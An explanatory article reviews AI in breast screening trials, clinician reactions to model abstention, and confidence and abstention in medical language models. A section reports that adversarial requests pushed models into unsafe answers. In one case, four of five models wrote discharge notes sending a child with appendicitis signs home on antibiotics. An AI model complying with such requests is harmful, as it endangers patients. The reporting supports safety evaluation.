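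| AITIC, Spain | Nobody reads scores 1 to 7 | Two radiologists read scores above 7 | AI findings |

### Double reading and interval cancers

In many European programmes, two radiologists read every exam independently. In Germany, if either of them finds something suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Of every 1,000 women screened, 118 had exams that went to a conference, 42 came back for tests, ten had a biopsy and six turned out to have cancer. Nearly all the reading therefore goes into exams in which nobody finds a cancer, and breast radiologists are scarce.

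Even two readers miss many cancers. In the German programme, screening detected about 70% of cancers from 2011 to 2016, according to figures cited in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Staff learn of false alarms within weeks, when further tests come back clear, but they learn of missed cancers much later, if at all, because women with normal results don't have biopsies.

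The usual way to count misses is to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled round. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes them as typically more aggressive. Not all of them are reading errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82, even in hindsight, so perfect human reading would have caught fewer than a third of these cancers.

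### MASAI: one reader or two

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is a randomised trial of about 105,900 women in southwest Sweden, half of whom had standard double reading. For the other half, commercial software called Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

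The score is a rank rather than a probability of cancer. According to *Personalized breast cancer screening with selective addition of digital breast tomosynthesis*, each score covers about a tenth of the exams in a screening population, and the top tenth contains more than 85% of the cancers. In a programme that finds six cancers per 1,000 women, about five would be among the 100 exams with a score of 10. Roughly 95% of the women in that group, whose exams get two readers, would therefore not have a detectable cancer.

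The saving in labour follows almost directly from the rule. Double reading 1,000 exams takes 2,000 readings. Using one reader for 900 of them and two for the other 100 takes 1,100, which is 45% fewer. The trial measured a 44.2% reduction in screen readings. But a Norwegian analysis, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, found that even halving the number of readings has only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because each reading takes 30 to 60 seconds and radiologists at breast centres have many other duties.

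Screening with AI support found more cancers despite using fewer readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). False positives did not rise significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the recall rate was 2.2% with AI support and 2.0% without, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

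*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results after at least two years of follow-up. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women (82 women) with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 (93 women) with standard reading. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

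### What non-inferiority means here

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin was 20%, so AI-supported reading would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate 20% higher than under double reading. The observed ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed.

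The same confidence interval is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and a difference of 11 women between groups of about 53,000 could easily be chance. The trial therefore did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, although much of the coverage reported a 12% reduction as a finding. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases", but the p-value was 0.41.

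Whether 20% is a reasonable margin is a value judgement. Applied to the 93 interval cancers in the control group, it amounts to about 19 more women with such a cancer. A health service might accept that risk to nearly halve the reading workload, especially if it can't find enough radiologists, but a patient who gains nothing from the saved labour might not.

The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is easy to overrate. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published percentages imply that screening found about 339 cancers with AI support and 262 without, a difference of 77. The group screened with AI support had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start, so most of the extra 77 would probably not otherwise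 have come to light within two years. AI support may have found them a round or more early, which could save lives. Some may also be cancers that would never have caused any harm, and these raise sensitivity just as much as the others.

### PRAIM: a tag and a safety net

PRAIM, the German study, tested a different product, Vara MG, between July 2021 and February 2023. Its design comes from decision referral, a method in which the model decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to radiologists, much as CoDoC does with its middle band. The model had less authority in PRAIM because radiologists still read every exam.

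The software has two thresholds, which the developers set using past German exams. Exams that score below the lower threshold get a "normal" tag in the radiologist's worklist. This applied to 57% of exams. The "safety net" covers exams that score above the upper threshold, about 1.5% of the total. The radiologist first reads such an exam without help. If they judge it unsuspicious, a warning appears with the suspicious region marked, and they have to either change their assessment or reject the warning. The software abstains on the exams in between, about two in five.

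Holding the warning back until the radiologist has formed an opinion should limit automation bias, and it makes the tool's contribution unusually easy to trace. In the AI group of 260,739 exams, 3,959 scored above the upper threshold. Radiologists initially dismissed 2,233 of these, which triggered the warning. They changed their minds in 1,077 cases, leading to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may be slightly too strong, because in more than half of the AI group's exams the other radiologist worked without the tool and might have spotted some of the cancers.

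Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were correct. The researchers plan to find out from follow-up over two to three years.

Radiologists also overruled the "normal" tag, sending 8,032 such exams to a consensus conference and recalling 1,905 women, 20 of whom had cancer. That is about 1%, compared with 38% of women recalled after a radiologist accepted a warning. Recalls against a "normal" prediction produced 94 false alarms for each cancer, so they would not be worthwhile under the 19-to-1 weighting from earlier examples. Many people would give a missed cancer more weight than that against an unnecessary recall, and a programme that leaves such exams unread has to choose a weighting explicitly.

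### How radiologists' choices biased PRAIM

Radiologists in PRAIM could choose, exam by exam, between the AI-supported viewer and their usual software, so exams were not randomised. An exam counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers submitted a report through the AI viewer. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they chose, and some got into the habit of reading all the tagged exams in the AI viewer and then switching to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer at first lacked a synchronised zoom and because colleagues at the consensus conference could not easily see annotations from a different viewer.

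This habit put too many healthy women in the AI group. If radiologists use a tool mainly for the easy exams, the AI group will contain few cancers, however good the tool is. In PRAIM, 59.4% of the AI group's exams had a "normal" prediction, compared with 53.3% of the control group's.

The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. Their new method gives most weight to exams that were about equally likely to end up in either group, judging by which radiologists read them and whether the model predicted "normal". Exams that almost always went to one viewer count for little. The adjustment changes the results a great deal:

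| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection is 17.6% higher with AI support (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recalls are slightly lower, though not significantly. Without adjustment, recalls are 16% higher, so the claim that the tool finds more cancers without more recalls depends on the statistical model. Eisemann and colleagues tested that model in several ways, including by analysing a placebo intervention that should have had no effect. This gave a difference of 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from about −10% to +12%, so the test could have missed a moderate bias. Some of the authors work for Vara, which makes the tool.

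The finding on detection is more robust, because detection was higher in the AI group even before the adjustment, when the group's surplus of easy exams would tend to lower it. The 204 cancers found after a warning are also direct evidence that doesn't depend on comparing the groups.

### AITIC: exams that nobody reads

In the PRAIM data, if nobody had read the exams tagged as normal, the adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than under standard reading, with 15% fewer recalls and 57% less reading. AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested this kind of rule prospectively on 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024.

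AITIC was a paired trial, so every exam went through both strategies. In the standard strategy, radiologists double-read each exam. In the AI strategy, Transpara scored each exam, low-risk exams counted as normal without any reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, sets the low-risk limit at a score of 7. A paired design is efficient because every woman serves as her own control. Standard reading also still covers the exams that the AI strategy skips.

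According to *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised the recall rate by 14.8% (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%), so it failed the non-inferiority test for recalls. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reports that the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5% but mistakenly says the strategy passed the test.

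The strategy can still be a good one despite failing that test. The figures imply that it found about 31 more cancers and led to about 220 more recalls, or six false alarms for each additional cancer. That is much better than the 18 false alarms per cancer in CoDoC's more sensitive setting. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy.

The main worry about leaving exams unread is missing the cancers among them. PRAIM gives one indication of how many there might be. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* gives a second, from Norwegian screening records, and Allegretto's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* reports a third, from a study at Johns Hopkins in the United States.

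| Data | Exams rated normal or low-risk | Share of diagnosed cancers |
|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, both groups | 57% | 45 of 2,881 (1.6%) |
| Norway, scores 1 to 7 | 71% | 21 of 688 (3.1%) |
| Johns Hopkins | 61% | 8 of 171 (4.7%) |

Standard reading in AITIC found about 197 cancers. If 1.6% to 4.7% of them had low scores, the AI strategy would have missed three to nine cancers that radiologists caught. The net gain of 31 cancers already accounts for such misses, but they would still be hard to defend to the women concerned, since six of the eight low-risk cancers at Johns Hopkins were invasive.

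A programme that stops reading low-scoring exams can no longer check that they are safe to skip. It would miss the few cancers among them at screening, so the tool's record on those exams would look perfect until interval cancers appeared. This is the selective labels problem (outcomes are known only for cases that someone chose to examine). A programme could guard against it by having radiologists read a random sample of the low-scoring exams.

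### Routing or marks?

MASAI and AITIC both used the score to decide how many people read an exam, and both showed those people the AI's findings. A programme might want only one of these changes, so it matters which one had the effect.

In the studies that *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* compares, designs that only displayed AI findings left the number of readings unchanged, while most of those that rerouted exams or replaced a reader cut it by about half or more. Extra arbitration can offset some of this saving. The number of exams needing arbitration quadrupled in one study where the AI took over one of the two independent readings, but it hardly changed in MASAI.

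MASAI's routing can't by itself explain the 29% increase in cancers detected, because it only reduced the number of readers. Exams with a score of 10 had two readers, as they would have had under standard double reading, and all the others had one. The radiologists must therefore have read differently when they had AI support. The AI's marks are the obvious reason, but radiologists may also look harder at an exam they know has a high score, or take more time over each exam when they have fewer to read.

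AITIC's recall rate supports the same conclusion. Leaving low-risk exams unread can only lower the recall rate, as it did in the PRAIM thought experiment. AITIC's rate rose, so radiologists must have recalled considerably more women from the remaining third of exams than standard readers did.

Studies in which AI marked images but did not decide how many radiologists read them have had mixed results. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each exam, the cancer detection rate was 5.70 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without, and recalls did not change significantly. At Johns Hopkins, which also normally uses single reading, the rate was 6.7 per 1,000 before the hospital introduced Transpara and 7.0 afterwards, a difference well within the range expected by chance. That study had fewer than 200 cancers in each period, so it could easily have missed an improvement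 as large as the Korean one.

A model can also help find more cancers without showing radiologists its results. ScreenTrustCAD used one this way, as an independent reader that could send suspicious exams to the consensus conference. One radiologist plus the model found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. The model alone found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists. Because it reported both results, ScreenTrustCAD comes closest among these studies to a full test of complementarity, although the differences in detection are small enough to be chance. The main results of MASAI, PRAIM and AITIC compare people using the tool with people working without it, so they do not show whether radiologists using the tool did better than the model alone.

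The MASAI team is now trying to separate the effects in its own data. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that the researchers are running the same software on the control group's exams, which radiologists read without it. They can then compare how radiologists judged low-scoring and high-scoring exams with and without AI support.

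### Overdiagnosis and deaths

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman, so she goes through unnecessary treatment. The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), a cancer still confined to the milk ducts, which may or may not become invasive. In PRAIM, the adjusted detection rate for DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a rise that was not statistically significant. More than half of the additional cancers were therefore DCIS. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that some of these DCIS cases would otherwise have turned up later as invasive cancers, and that only follow-up can show how many.

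Overdiagnosis is less of a concern in MASAI, because most of its additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This is reassuring, but some small invasive tumours also grow too slowly to matter. The next screening round, which Lång's team plans to study, should be more informative. If AI support found cancers early, radiologists should find fewer in the same women next time. If the surplus never shrinks, overdiagnosis becomes the likelier explanation.

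None of these studies has measured deaths from breast cancer. Lång told Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure" of mortality. Even if that is right, MASAI only ruled out an increase of 20% or more in that rate. Most encouragingly, the AI group had fewer of the dangerous kinds of interval cancer, with 75 invasive cancers compared with 89 in the other group, and 43 of the more aggressive subtypes compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive only. Many Swedish regions have nonetheless started to adopt AI-supported reading.

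Reading mammograms better can do little to find tumours that don't show on them, but a programme can use the score to choose who gets another kind of test. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial involving women whose mammograms were negative but whom an AI model rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among the others.

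### Other software, other countries

MASAI tested one product on one type of mammography machine in one country. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, raised this in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), and noted that the radiologists were fairly experienced. According to AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026), 14 of the 16 had more than five years' experience. The researchers accept these limits and add that they did not record race or ethnicity. PRAIM partly answers Miranda Gómez's objection, since it used different software, 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers, but it was not randomised.

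Even the same product changes over time. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* finds that the share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% in version 1.7 of a model to 93.5% in version 2.1, while the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. The update looks like an improvement, but a rule such as "two readers for a score of 10" no longer selects quite the same exams. Thresholds may also need resetting at a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography model on live cases at 12 British sites, where the cases differed enough from the earlier data that researchers had to recalibrate the threshold.

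These findings are even harder to apply in the United States. American radiologists normally read mammograms alone, so MASAI's rule would save no work there and would add some by giving high-scoring exams a second reader. Recall rates are also far higher, at more than 12% at Johns Hopkins compared with about 2% in MASAI. American centres increasingly use digital breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. In AITIC, all of the gain in detection came from ordinary digital mammography. With tomosynthesis, detection and recalls stayed about the same, although the AI strategy still cut the workload by 65.5%.

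The PRISM trial should give a clearer answer. UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence* describes it as the first large randomised trial of AI in breast screening in the United States. It also uses Transpara. Researchers plan to include about 400,000 mammograms, mostly tomosynthesis, from six medical centres over two years, and to randomly assign each one to be read with or without AI. Because the centres will otherwise keep their usual workflow, PRISM will test AI assistance without MASAI's routing. FindATrial's *Screening mammograms with or without AI assistance for breast cancer detection*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, still listed sites as recruiting in June 2026.

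England began a larger trial in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial will cost £10 million and that nearly 700,000 women are expected to take part over three years.

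## What clinicians do when the model declines to answer

Simulations of deferral, including CoDoC's, assume that when a tool gives no advice on a case, clinicians decide as they would without the tool. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine American states. It did not fully hold, because clinicians were more likely to leave out a needed treatment when the tool abstained than when they worked without a tool.

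### One patient, three predictions

The experiment used written cases of acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem with three common causes. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient can have any combination of the three conditions, or none, so every case requires three separate decisions.

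The tool gave each condition a score from 0 to 100, with 50 or more meaning "likely", so it could abstain on one condition and still advise on the others. For instance, the screen might show 85 for heart failure, 10 for COPD and, for pneumonia, only the words "the model defers to you". A tool that answers a single yes-or-no question gives no advice when it abstains, but in this example the clinician already has a plausible explanation, heart failure, and may treat that without thinking hard about pneumonia.

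The 45 cases came from real patients. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the true diagnoses, and the researchers used those diagnoses to choose which of the 135 predictions to withhold. They chose 28 and included some correct ones (about 11%), because a real system would sometimes withhold good advice. Of the other 107 predictions, 91% were correct, so about ten wrong ones were still shown.

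A hospital could not decide when the tool should abstain this way, because nobody knows the true diagnosis at that point. The approach is useful in an experiment because it separates people's reaction to abstention from the quality of the method that triggers it. A real method would probably withhold more good advice and let more bad advice through.

Each clinician treated nine patients, the first three without AI as a baseline and the other six with the tool. Three of those six involved at least one of the 28 predictions. By random assignment, 125 clinicians saw every prediction and 134 saw the deferral message in place of those 28.

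### More missed treatments

The table gives results for the decisions related to the 28 predictions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A false negative means the clinician did not give a needed treatment, and a false positive means the clinician gave an unnecessary one.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
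| False negatives | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| False positives | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

Wrong predictions led clinicians to give more unnecessary treatment and to miss more needed treatment. When the tool withheld those predictions, unnecessary treatment returned to its level without the tool, but missed treatment did not fall. Out of 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians missed about 31 when working alone and 42 when the tool abstained. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may well be the more harmful error in this condition.

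The false-negative rate was practically the same whether the tool abstained or gave bad advice. The rate was higher with abstention than with no tool.

Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. The drop was not statistically significant, but the researchers had recruited only enough people to detect a fall of ten percentage points, so they could easily have missed a real fall of seven.

There is also reason to be cautious about the rise in false negatives, because the researchers' preregistered primary outcome was the accuracy of diagnosis, not treatment. Abstention looks much better on that measure. Clinicians were correct 63% of the time alone, 53% with the predictions shown and 62% with them withheld. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46% when the tool abstained, but the increase was not statistically significant.

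The tool also helped with the 107 treatment decisions for which everyone in the AI groups saw a prediction. Clinicians got 76% of these right alone, 81% when shown every prediction and 83% in the group with abstention. Combining these with the 28 decisions where predictions were withheld, weighted by number, gives rough overall accuracies of 73% for clinicians alone, 74% for the model alone, 75% for clinicians shown every prediction and 77% for clinicians with abstention. Selective prediction therefore seems to have helped clinicians do slightly better than either they or the model did alone, although the intervals are too wide to be sure and choosing which predictions to show required knowing the correct answers. A simulation that assumed clinicians would handle the withheld decisions as well as they did alone would have predicted 79%.

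### Why a blank might count as a "no"

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the deferral message to mean that the tool had found no sign of the condition. Or they may have given more weight to the conditions whose scores they could see, because these came to mind more easily.

The researchers had tried to prevent the first misunderstanding. Before they could use the tool, clinicians in the abstention group had to select the statement that a deferral does not indicate whether the patient has the condition. But people can select the right statement and still read a deferral as reassurance a few patients later.

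Earlier experience with decision support tools may help clinicians when a model abstains. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, false negatives rose from 30% when they worked alone to 43% with abstention. Among the 78 who had, false negatives rose only from 35% to 37%, and accuracy returned fully to its baseline of 61%. This was an exploratory comparison without significance tests, and only 37 of the experienced clinicians were in the abstention group. The experienced clinicians were also older, more often male and more often physicians, so something other than experience could explain the difference.

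Longer medical training protected clinicians more against wrong predictions than against abstentions. Wrong predictions reduced the accuracy of nurse practitioners and physician assistants by 18 points and that of physicians by ten. When the tool abstained, false negatives rose by about the same amount in both groups.

The setting limits how far these findings apply to a hospital ward. The clinicians were completing a 20-minute online survey for a gift card, with no patient at risk, and they had little training with the tool. Random assignment makes the two AI groups comparable, but because the cases without AI always came first, differences between working alone and working with AI could partly reflect tiredness or growing familiarity with the task.

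### A wildlife task where the message helped

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found that a deferral message could make people more accurate. They asked 198 people to say whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The model would defer on all the photographs, because its scores for them fell in a middle band much like CoDoC's. Each person judged 80 photographs: 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both.

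People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with the note alone. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the note as a sign that the image was hard and concentrated more, but the experiment did not measure effort. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the tool abstained, but they did not make better decisions than they had alone.

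Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy overall. The researchers had chosen the images so that the model was right on exactly half of them. Without the note, showing the prediction reduced people's accuracy by 8.7 points when it was wrong and raised it by 5.1 points when it was right. People already tended to agree with the model on the images it got right, which left less room for improvement.

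Differences between the two tasks could explain the different results. Participants answered only one question about each photograph, so no neighbouring prediction could draw their attention away from it. Looking harder at a photograph can also reveal an animal on the horizon, while rereading a patient's notes may not settle whether the patient has pneumonia. Bondi and colleagues did not expect their specific results to hold for other datasets or levels of expertise.

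### Auditors that hide poor advice

The deferral messages in both experiments told people that the tool had abstained. Software can also hide a prediction when a second model, an "auditor", estimates that the first is likely to be wrong or is very uncertain. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated this with emergency department records from Nashville and Boston. In the triage task, the main model predicted which patients would die or need intensive care within 24 hours.

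Hiding predictions did little good in Nashville or Boston. In Nashville, staff-assigned triage levels had an AUC of 0.772, compared with 0.868 for the model. Simulated clinicians reached 0.796 when they saw every prediction, but only 0.773 to 0.784 when an auditor hid some of them, depending on the auditor's design. The pattern was the same in Boston. The model was better than the staff, so hiding its output mostly removed useful warnings.

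The auditors were more useful where the staff were better than the model. In predicting which Nashville patients would return within 30 days of discharge, the staff's decisions had an AUC of 0.905, compared with 0.814 for the model. Showing every prediction lowered the simulated clinicians' AUC to 0.814, while using the auditors kept it between 0.905 and 0.914. In Boston, though, the simulated clinicians did slightly worse with even the best auditor than with no tool.

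All the clinicians in this study were simulated. They accepted every warning about certain patients, such as those who were elderly or had many chronic conditions, and a fifth of the warnings about others. They ignored any prediction that a patient was less ill than staff had thought, and hidden predictions had no effect on them. The simulation therefore could not show clinicians undertreating patients because a prediction was missing, which is the problem Jabbour and colleagues found. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how people interpret a missing alert.

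### Getting a confidence figure from a language model

A tool can abstain at the right moments only if it has some sign that its answer may be wrong. The models described so far give a score for a fixed question. A large language model writes text instead, and developers commonly get a confidence figure from it in one of three ways.

One way to estimate a model's confidence is to use the probabilities of its answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If a question has options A to D, software can read off the probability of each letter. This is harder with free text because, as *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) points out, the probability of a string of words is not the probability of the decision it expresses. For example, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same diagnosis, but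 the model divides its probability between them. Some companies also don't release token probabilities for their reasoning models.

Another way is to ask the model how sure it is. The reply, such as "90%", is also generated text and may not match how often the model is right. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave the same numeric confidence for patients unlike any in their training data as for textbook cases.

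The third method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and measure agreement. If eight out of ten answers are pneumonia, the agreement is 80%. This works without access to the token probabilities, but it takes more computation, and software has to recognise different wordings of the same answer. It also can't detect a mistake the model makes every time.

In the studies of medical models that Tang and Chen review, both stated confidence and token probabilities were weak indicators of whether an answer was right. Testoni and Calixto (2026) add in *Mind the Gap* that the reliability of such measures depends on the clinical specialty and question type. An abstention threshold that works in one specialty may therefore fail in another.

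Tang and Chen's own remedy is to train a medical image model to output a probability for each possible answer directly. This reduced calibration error by up to a factor of ten compared with the same underlying model trained to write its answers. Accuracy was similar on most tasks, although the text version was better at counting cells. The new version also learned from more labels per image, so the change of format may not explain all of the improvement.

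### Do medical language models abstain when they should?

Lack of medical knowledge is no longer the main obstacle. The leading models in Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) ranking answer about 96% of medical exam questions correctly. Researchers can delete the correct option from the same kind of question to test whether a model abstains.

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) did this with five models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer versions have since replaced. Although the instructions allowed the models to abstain, they chose a wrong option on 53% to 82% of the altered questions. Adding an instruction that stressed safety reduced the average rate from about 70% to 48%. Four of the models remained almost as accurate on unaltered questions. The fifth, Grok 3, improved the most on the altered questions but got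 noticeably fewer of the unaltered ones right.

An exam question with the right option removed differs somewhat from an uncertain case, because the description still contains enough information for a diagnosis. A model that picks the nearest alternative may be reproducing a pattern from exams. Other tests remove the information needed for a diagnosis. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) even hid the question, and leading models still rarely abstained.

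Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, deleted key clinical details from questions, added an option to abstain, or did both. They measured uncertainty by the number of answers in a conformal prediction set with a 10% tolerated error rate. Adding the option increased uncertainty far more than deleting the details did. Part of this may be mechanical, because an extra option can make the set larger. But clinicians can't easily interpret a tool's abstentions if it becomes cautious because of the answer format and hardly reacts to missing evidence. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning helped little.

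Handler and colleagues also tested open-ended health questions, using other language models to grade the replies. When a question lacked important context, models answered too readily in 5% to 36% of cases if it signalled an emergency and in 73% to 96% if it sounded harmless. Requests written to push models into unsafe answers succeeded 59% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. One such request described a five-year-old with classic signs of appendicitis and asked for notes sending the child home with oral antibiotics. Four of the five models complied.

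### Asking for more information

Often the right response to missing information is to ask for it. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three models choose between giving a diagnosis, requesting one more fact and handing the case to a clinician. They used 50 synthetic patients, each at four stages, with 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the record visible. In 137 of the 200 situations, the models did not all choose the same action. With the full record, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis 92% of the time, while Qwen 3.8 asked for more information half the time, although no more was available.

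Qwen was more likely to give a diagnosis after receiving the fact it had requested (68% of cases) than after receiving a randomly chosen one (57%), but its diagnoses were not clearly more accurate. About two-thirds were correct either way.

Letting Qwen ask for more information also reduced its correct diagnoses much more than its wrong ones. When it could only decide or abstain, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. When it could also ask, it made 78 correct and 30 wrong. Some of the loss came from the test's rules, which ended a case if Qwen asked for information that did not exist, whereas a clinician could have replied that there was nothing more. Nobody had labelled which cases the models should have deferred, so the study can't show which of the three had the best policy.

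### What to say instead of "the model defers to you"

A clinician who isn't told why the model declined to answer may not know what to do next. A blurred X-ray calls for another X-ray, a patient unlike those in the training data calls for independent judgement, and a score close to the threshold might justify a further test. Stating the reason would help the clinician tell these situations apart. Whether it would also reduce undertreatment is unknown, because Jabbour and colleagues tested only one message and Bondi and colleagues varied only whether people saw the deferral and the prediction.

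The message could also address the suspected misunderstanding, for example with "Pneumonia not assessed. This does not make it less likely." Requiring an answer for each condition is probably not enough, because Jabbour and colleagues' form already required one. Asking for the clinician's view on the deferred condition before showing the other scores might work better, much as PRAIM's software held back its warning until the radiologist had read the exam.

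A more drastic option is to withhold every score for a patient whenever the tool abstains on one. This would remove the misleading contrast between a blank and the scores shown beside it. But in the respiratory failure cases, it would also have hidden 41 other predictions, most of them correct.

Showing the doubtful prediction with a warning looks less promising. In the wildlife experiment, the published averages imply that people were correct about 59% of the time when they saw both the note and the prediction, compared with 61.9% when they saw only the note.

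Explaining in advance when the tool will advise may also affect how people treat its later advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. One group got advice on every decision. The other learned beforehand that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, and on two decisions saw only "No advice available." Both groups then got the same kind of advice on the last two decisions.

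Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53% of those in the abstention group accepted the later advice, compared with 38% of those who had always received advice. Among everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower in the abstention group (68% compared with 73%), which could be chance. The researchers think the confident people accepted more advice because they were relieved not to have to weigh so many recommendations against their own judgement. But where the abstention group got no advice, the other group was told to pick a different option, even if their first choice was just as good. Confident people may have found this pointless advice irritating, in which case some of the difference is due to that irritation rather than to abstention.

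## Radiologists shown AI probabilities: why good advice did not help on average

When a tool gives advice, the person still has to combine it with what they already know. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did no better on average with AI predictions, although the AI was more accurate than most of the 227 participants.

### Four versions of the same X-ray

The participants read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's health system. The AI, CheXpert, was a network trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It used only the image to give a probability for each of a list of findings. Radiologists usually also have a clinical history, which includes the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This history can clarify an ambiguous image. For example, a cloudy patch in the lung might be fluid, pus or blood, but pus from pneumonia is more likely if the patient has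 a persistent cough.

In a two-by-two design, radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with AI probabilities, with the patient's history, or with both. For each finding, they used a slider to estimate the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The two broad findings in the main analysis are cloudy areas in the lungs (airspace opacity) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

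Most participants (159) each assessed 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. This is enough to compare averages, but it doesn't show how seeing the AI's prediction changes a radiologist's opinion of a particular patient. Another 33 radiologists, from a Vietnamese hospital group, therefore assessed each of 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier assessments. The gap seems to have worked, because their estimates moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients without AI and then reassessed them with it.

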